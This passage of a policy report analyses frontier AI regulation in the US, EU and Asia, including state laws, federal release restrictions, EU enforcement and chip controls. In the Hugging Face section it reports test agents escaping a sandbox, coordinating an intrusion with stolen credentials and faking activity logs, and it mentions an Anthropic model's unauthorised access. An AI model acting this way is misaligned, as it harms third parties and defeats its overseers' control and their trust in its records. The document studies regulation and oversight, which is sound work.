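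Both testing bodies also have a duty to help the industry. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that UK AISI works with security officials to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and its parent department exists to promote economic growth. The old Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated reactors. Because of CAISI's conflict, some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Department of War. The Department of War would have its own interest, since it wants to use the models that CAISI tests.

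## How has the United States used its hold over the leading developers?

CAISI's engineers can test a frontier model but cannot stop a company from releasing it. Other American officials can do more, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, within reach of American courts and prosecutors. Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI by the autumn of 2026, so the states and the executive branch have done most of the regulating. State legislators and attorneys general rely on published disclosures and lawsuits, while the White House and the Commerce Department rely on national security powers and private agreements with companies. The theory of liberal market economies broadly predicts the states' approach but not the federal one.

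### What three states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor of Illinois signed in July 2026, copy most of it. All three use California's computing threshold for a frontier model and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the three laws.

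| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

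Under all three laws, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using models in-house. Companies write their own commitments, but breaking them is illegal, so a company that makes detailed promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. In California, a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

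The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine per violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out.

California's law faced its first public test in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The accusation had to come from outsiders because the state has no routine way of checking compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's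 suspicions. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

Illinois tries to close this gap with audits. From January 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the report. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as carmakers did with their testing firms. The auditor reports on whether the company follows the law and its own framework, but does not have to decide whether a model is safe.

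### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test of experimental models, AI agents escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave notes for one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and concluded that they wanted the answers to the test. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

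At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, although the state's reporting rule seemed designed for just such a case. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a realised catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

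The official's reading is open to challenge. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not trying to provoke deception. Whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, and a reporting rule that leaves this judgement to the company will miss cases. The rule's other three categories leave out near misses, which aviation investigators value most. The June 2026 House discussion draft handled near misses better. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition did not require actual harm, although it left out deception altogether.

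The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators the company had invited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated the problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed further cases of agents acting without authorisation.

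Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after eight members of Congress called the risks "hypothetical". Wiener was running for Congress in 2026 with large donations from AI company employees, so he had a stake in the argument. A shutdown switch would have done little in July, because OpenAI did not know it needed to use one. Audits are a stronger argument for the bill, since an auditor might have found the weak monitoring before the agents did.

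### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while telling the public that its controls were strict. He seeks court orders changing how OpenAI works, restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but California courts have sometimes counted every person misled as a separate violation.

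OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's claim that other developers share the problem, but that does not excuse misleading statements if Bonta can prove OpenAI made them. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

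OpenAI told the attorney general's office during its investigation that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint. Although the two figures may rest on different definitions, officials with legal powers obtained a number that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta, the company otherwise answered with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted communications. A court can order OpenAI to produce more. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General has also joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from the company.

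All of this fits the prediction that regulation in a liberal economy makes facts public through disclosure and lawsuits. It also confirms that approach's main weakness. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and if he wins, a judge in San Francisco will have to decide what counts as adequate containment of an AI agent, probably with help from experts hired by each side.

### The case for transparency first

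Many policy researchers think governments should start with disclosure and leave stricter rules until they know more. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends SB 53 on these grounds. To address the evidence dilemma, the report proposes letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to publish the evidence and giving public bodies the means to check it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks.

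The argument depends on verification, and California has done much more trusting than verifying. Singer and colleagues accept that the state needs stronger independent evaluation and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The Hugging Face attack strengthens the case for the first two, and neither requires a licensing system. Legislators could redefine a critical safety incident to include unauthorised access to other people's computers, whether or not anybody is hurt. Since the attack, OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have called for a stronger SB 53.

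People in this small field also move between writing the rules, advising on them and working under them. One of the Carnegie report's writers now works for California's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic. One of its advisers, Dean Ball, who proposed a system of private certifiers in 2025, has joined OpenAI. Evans might have recognised these ties as embeddedness, but the state's autonomy is harder to see.

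Industry groups have resisted even disclosure laws. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, the trade group Chamber of Progress told the governor that the bill would "be an eviction notice" for the state's AI startups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. At that stage the bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train models, so few startups had reason to worry. The complaint about conflicting state laws is more reasonable. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, but so far the three laws are similar enough that Latham & Watkins expect a company that complies in California and New York to need only modest changes in Illinois, apart from the audit.

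### How Washington held back three models

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration mostly dismissed national security concerns about AI and tried to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks.

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Export law lets the department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares some kinds of it with foreigners inside the United States. An online model serves customers in many countries, which may explain why the export controls led to a model going offline.

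The decision formally belonged to the department, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including David Sacks, his former AI adviser; Susie Wiles, his chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary; and several business leaders. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, seems to have had less influence. Politico named seven officials who weighed in on the first response to Mythos, including the national cyber director and the Commerce official in charge of export controls. Chris Fall, then the head of CAISI, was not among those named.

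Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities, and CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. He then held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

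The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later approved it, although no statute required OpenAI to seek approval. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a formally voluntary review process for new frontier models, and the administration has not published the testing framework. After Mythos went offline, other developers would have had good reason to take part in the reviews.

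Leading companies signed an accord with the president on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check. The accord is voluntary and gives no outsider the right to enforce it.

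### Fast capacity or favouritism?

At the federal level, officials around the president decided which models Americans could use, which is surprising for a liberal market economy. Guardiancich and Guidi's model suggests that such an economy would have an unusually independent agency, a clear statute and companies that challenge the agency's decisions in court. Bonta, an elected official who doesn't answer to the White House, comes closer to that kind of independent regulator, though he has no engineering agency to support him.

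One can read this as proof of real capacity. The administration restricted the country's most capable models without waiting for new legislation. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from public notice and from the usual route for challenging an agency in court, so companies had few ways to delay the restrictions. The FAA, by comparison, let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. Linda Weiss's view that American technological power runs through the security agencies fits these events much better than the label "liberal".

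The less flattering reading is that the decisions depended on who had influence with the president. The administration published no criteria, so developers could not know what would get a model blocked or released. Drug companies design better trials because they know what the FDA will demand, but an AI developer in 2026 could learn more about its chances of approval from a well-connected lobbyist than from a safety test. Since the administration has also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos was more dangerous than the models that were released.

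Both readings can be true, and the events do not show how the administration would treat a dangerous model from a company it liked. Anthropic was out of favour at the White House when officials acted against it. The delay of GPT-5.6 suggests that officials did not use this power only against Anthropic, but the reasons for the delay and the approval are unknown, and a quick decision made for bad reasons would have looked much the same from outside.

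Regardless of anyone's motives, the federal interventions also did little about what companies do with unreleased models on their own computers. Officials used export powers and release approvals to control the release of models, but the Hugging Face attack came from experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. The accord's auditors could inspect such models if the companies let them.

### Three bills in Congress

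Members of Congress have tried to replace this improvised system with a law. The House draft of June 2026, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required developers to publish frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits twice a year by licensed private bodies. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* calls it a "visibility" bill and not a "control" bill. Developers would have had to hire an auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Bullock thought it was the best federal proposal so far, but harmful on balance because it would have overridden state laws for three years.

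On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the draft's provisions on frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. After the summer's incidents, the debate moved quickly towards control. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, but they still wanted to override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws.

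By early December there were three serious bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, as a discussion draft | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
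| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Approval before release | Models must meet federal safety standards | Every advanced model needs a licence | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block | The commerce secretary can block a release, and can issue emergency halt orders almost immediately | The government can refuse approval | The government can block dangerous models |

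The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with what happened in July. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and from inside the company they might also notice trouble during training. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a clear claim. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, so it could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. But most of these measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

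Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce formal licensing, which developers have resisted since Sam Altman changed his mind about it. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as, in effect, formalising what the administration already does. Developers worry about losing ground to foreign competitors, and there is a wider fear that licensing would discourage development, but these objections were stronger when developers needed no approval at all. A company that must get permission anyway may do better under a statute with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal than under officials who can change their minds without explanation.

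Licensing could still fail for lack of staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that a check before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity, because CAISI would have to keep pace with every new frontier model. It adds that, with about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from nothing. CAISI could not do either job on its present budget, and under the bills that rely on private verifiers it would still need staff who can tell good testing from bad.

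All three bills leave the new regulator in the Commerce Department, where it would have the kind of conflict of interest that Congress ended for nuclear power in 1974. The SAFE AI Act also gives the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time, the power to block a release.

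## Can a state regulate developers based in another country?

American officials could hold back Mythos and GPT-5.6 because Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies. Most countries have no frontier developer. The United States accounted for just over half of the notable AI models that the UN panel counted for 2025. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%, though their data covered only 10–20% of the total.

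Staff are a little more spread out. Google DeepMind is based in London, although its parent company is in California. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in cities such as Dublin, London and Zurich. Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, is in Paris. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, puts Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore in a group of "middle powers". These governments face a few powerful AI companies, most of them foreign.

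A government can set conditions on foreign developers' access to its market, or it can control something they need, such as advanced chips. The EU relies on its market, while the United States has restricted Chinese developers' access to chips.

### What the EU requires of foreign developers

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 51, officials presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, and it can change the threshold as the technology develops. Developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, so officials have someone to send demands to.

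*Article 55* obliges the developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The EU can therefore monitor and constrain developers, but they do not need its approval to release a model.

No harmonised standard covers these duties, so developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to send the EU AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing it. It also agrees to report incidents by set deadlines, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days for reporting in most cases.

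The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list. The EU AI Act still binds companies that do not sign. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that these companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

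### What the Commission has done so far

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model through remote access, and fine a developer. Under Article 93, it can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. The Act does not let the Commission search a developer's offices over these models, as it could in a competition case. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's safety evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began.

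The European Commission calls its technical discussions with developers the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents AI companies in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients. She said some developers did not receive requests because officials had already talked closely with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

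The Commission's tone hardened after more became known about that summer's incidents. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman who said on 11 September that it was "high time" for the developers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case. In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, but officials judged them insufficient.

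The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that officials were preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers began, the Commission had announced no evaluation, restriction or fine under these rules.

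Four months is a short time, and Christoph points out that the Commission opened its first cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of gaining the powers but imposed no fines in the first year. The more serious weakness is how the EU found out about the attack on Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

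It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents at all, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

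The incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also treats some internal uses of a model as putting it on the market, for instance when the model is essential to a service the company sells. An experimental hacking test does not fit that description well. If the Commission loses the argument, its powers over a new model will begin only when the developer releases it, so they would not cover incidents like those of 2026.

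### Comply, evade or leave

Article 101 caps a fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face at most €600 million, about eleven days' sales. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The same cap applies to a developer that withholds access to its model or gives misleading answers, so hiding evidence does not lower the maximum fine. California's maximum is much lower, at $1 million per violation.

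Whether €600 million is enough depends on what else the developer stands to gain or lose. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game in several steps. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tighten enforcement or tolerate the evasion. The companies can respond by leaving the market.

Suppose that the developer with a €20 billion turnover makes a profit of €1 billion a year in the EU, and that it sees a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine of €600 million if it ignores a rule. Ignoring the rule would cost it €150 million on average, so it will comply only if complying costs less. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the Commission takes its model off the market for a year, the average cost rises to €400 million, and the developer will accept much more expensive safety measures.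 The figures are invented and leave out reputational damage, but they show why the power to withdraw a model matters more than the fine. Even if the fine were certain, the developer would not leave Europe, because staying would still be profitable.

Companies also exploit differences between countries' rules, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. A developer can train its models where the rules are loosest, release them there first, and tell other governments that strict rules will cost them investment. Governments can close these gaps by insisting on their own rules, but then developers have to adapt to each market separately, which is expensive. *AI regulation* (2025) argues that governments and companies face a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and these adaptation costs, and predicts pressure for common rules within clubs of countries with similar interests.

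In 2025, Lancieri and colleagues expected countries to take separate approaches, which they have, and the United States to offer developers a permissive home. But American officials have since held back three models, and three American states have passed their own frontier AI laws. An American developer that left Europe would still face oversight at home, so regulatory arbitrage is less attractive than it looked a year earlier. That could change again, since the White House can reverse the decisions behind the federal restrictions.

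### Do EU rules spread beyond Europe?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules worldwide even though the law binds them only in Europe. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) sets out five conditions for it. The market must be large, the regulator capable, and the rules strict. The regulated activity must be hard to move out of the regulator's reach, and separate versions for different markets must be impractical or too expensive.

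Frontier models meet the first condition, since the EU has about 450 million mostly prosperous people and OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users there in 2025. Regulatory capacity is the weak point, because the AI Office has strong legal powers but a small technical staff. The AI Act is stricter than American state laws in most respects, since it gives officials access to models and the power to withdraw them, but the American government has been stricter in practice about model releases.

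Bradford's fourth condition holds for consumers, who are unlikely to move abroad to use a chatbot, but not for harm. A criminal in another country could attack a European hospital using a model that its developer has never sold in Europe, and the Act would not apply to that model. Open-weight models raise a similar problem. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, but Italians could still download the model and run it themselves.

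Developers can also withhold a model from Europe or offer a different one there, so the fifth condition fails in part. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, does not let companies based in the EU use the models that process images. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about four months after its American release. Both cases show that a developer can do without Europe for a while, although the companies were concerned mainly about privacy law and general legal uncertainty, and the AI Act's rules for these models were not yet in force.

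Safeguards are even easier to vary by country. After an outcry over sexualised images made with Grok, X said in January 2026 that it would block the tool from showing real people in revealing clothing in countries where such images are illegal. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act that month (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

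A Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, is more plausible for testing, record-keeping and security, which are hard to divide by country, than for decisions about when to release a model and what it will refuse to do. If a developer tests whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing it in Europe, the result applies in every market. The developer also can't easily protect the model's weights from theft for European users alone.

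Market pressure can work quickly when a regulator is willing to use it. Italy's privacy regulator objected to ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country. OpenAI restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data. Italy won these changes even though it had a far smaller market than the whole EU and no frontier developer. But its demands were easy to meet, and a demand to delay a new model for six months would be a harder test of market pressure.

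A developer's home government can also retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law. Commission officials deciding whether to restrict an American model must therefore consider possible tariffs on European exports as well as the model's risks.

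### What Germany and France add

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models itself, so German business associations and French ministries have no formal part in enforcement. Reliance on national authorities weakened enforcement of the EU's privacy law. The Irish authority oversees many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, and Lancieri and colleagues say that those companies captured it. With central enforcement, a developer cannot choose a sympathetic national regulator, as European carmakers could.

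National governments had more influence when the EU wrote the rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding obligations for the most capable general models and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. The French developer Mistral was lobbying for lighter rules at the time, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who held shares in the company. Germany also had a developer, Aleph Alpha. The final Act kept binding duties but applied the most demanding ones only to models with systemic risk. Lancieri and colleagues cite Mistral as a company that partly captured European regulation.

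In February 2024, about two weeks after two European Parliament committees approved the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. The announcement embarrassed politicians who had defended the company as Europe's independent alternative to American technology. The episode shows how a national champion can win support for a policy that also benefits its foreign partners, though it does not show that the lobbying was dishonest.

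In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on time. It later proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which fall on many European manufacturers. The official reason was that the standards were late, but the EU may also have found it easier to stay firm on rules that mostly bind American companies. If so, the EU's lack of leading frontier developers makes its officials more independent of the industry but less informed about it.

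CERRE adds that when an industry consists of a few powerful companies, they can bargain with the state or capture it. The EU can bargain better than any of its members alone, which is the best argument for acting at EU level.

A domestic developer can still help a regulator. French officials can visit Mistral, hire its engineers and learn how a training run works without asking an American company for permission. In 2025, France also set up a national institute for evaluating AI that links its cybersecurity agency with public research laboratories. German engineers know how to test complex machinery. The Commission can use French and German specialists as outside experts, but their experience lags behind the most advanced models because neither country has a company that trains models as capable as the best American ones.

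A country with its own AI developer can still depend on other countries. Tran (2026) points out in *Who Can Change Course?* that a model hosted at home may need chips, software tools and updates from abroad. The French developer Mistral, for example, trains its models on Nvidia's chips. This dependence limits what France can do for Mistral, and it gives the government that controls the chips leverage over developers in other countries.

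### Chips as a lever

The United States cannot send inspectors to the Chinese developers Moonshot or DeepSeek, but it can decide who may buy Nvidia's best chips. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software, so the United States can regulate a sale between two foreign companies.

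These controls left a gap because they covered exports of chips but not remote use of them. A Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and train its models over the internet without importing anything. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centre owners now have a reason to find out who their largest customers are, since they need the chips more than they need any one customer.

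The effect on developers could be large. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. No fine or request under the AI Act has affected a developer nearly as much.

American chip controls limit how much a foreign developer can train but don't regulate how carefully it does so. A Chinese company that tests its models thoroughly faces the same restrictions as one that does not, because Washington's main aim is to keep China from catching up. American officials also learn little from the controls about what Chinese developers are building. Washington could use the controls to regulate frontier risk by attaching safety conditions to its licences, for instance by letting a foreign developer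 rent chips only if it reports incidents and allows outside testing. But Chinese companies would probably see the tests as spying.

Supply controls also act slowly and weaken over time. Chips that a developer already has will keep working for years, and export rules cannot halt a training run that is under way. Every restriction gives China a stronger reason to build its own chips. Once it has enough, the United States will lose its influence over developers whose models may be just as dangerous.

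### Could other countries in the chip chain do the same?

American companies design most advanced AI chips, but no country makes them alone.

| | What it supplies | How its government has used this position |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML is the only commercial maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns | Has refused to license exports of these machines to China since 2019 |
| Taiwan | TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips | Began requiring licences for exports to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2025 |
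| Japan | Chemicals and equipment that advanced chip factories need | Restricted three chemicals for South Korean chipmakers in 2019, and chip equipment in 2023 |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips use | Has mostly adapted to American controls |

Each of these countries could disrupt frontier AI, but none could easily use its position to regulate a particular developer. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to the cloud companies that run OpenAI's models. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports because OpenAI had refused to let officials test a model, the ban would hurt Anthropic and Google just as much, along with makers of phones and cars. The resulting chip shortage might take a year or more to affect OpenAI.

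Taiwan is closer to the developers in the supply chain, because TSMC makes chips for identifiable customers such as Nvidia and Google. Taiwan could in principle demand that those customers sell only to data centres that meet safety conditions. But it depends on the United States for its defence and would be unlikely to confront Washington over the conduct of an American company. Japan and South Korea also rely on American security guarantees. The Netherlands has a further weakness, since ASML builds essential parts of its most advanced machines in San Diego, where American law applies.

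Past attempts to use a position in the supply chain as leverage have often backfired. In 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips. South Korea found other suppliers and paid its own companies to make substitutes. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, it had lost some of its customers. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention in November.

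Controls on chip supply would work better if countries imposed them together. The Netherlands and Japan both tightened export controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 after talks with the United States, so buyers could not simply switch from one country's suppliers to the other's. A similar group could agree to supply new chips only to data centres that report very large training runs to a common body. That would give countries without a frontier developer some of the information they most lack about developers abroad. The agreement would need American consent, because Nvidia designs the chips and American companies own most of the data centres. ASML's interests might also complicate Dutch support, since the company became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025.

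## Do China, Japan and South Korea regulate more firmly because their states guide industry?

In November 2020, Chinese officials halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. A government that can do this to one of its most admired companies could presumably stop a dangerous AI model too. Japanese and South Korean officials spent decades deciding which industries would get credit, foreign technology and protection from imports, so they might also be expected to have the power to restrain companies. All three countries have their own AI developers, so these expectations can be tested.

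### How a Chinese chatbot gets permission to launch

Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering them to the Chinese public. This applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly every chatbot. Officials call the procedure a filing, but it works like a licence because a company may not launch until they accept it.

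The company first assesses its own service by sampling its training data and checking the model's answers against TC260's standard. It submits the results to its provincial cyberspace office, along with its user agreement, instructions for data labelers, list of blocked keywords and bank of test questions. Provincial officials read the file and test the service themselves, then send the case to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision. The process usually takes months. An app that only calls a model already on the register needs a lighter registration with the local office.

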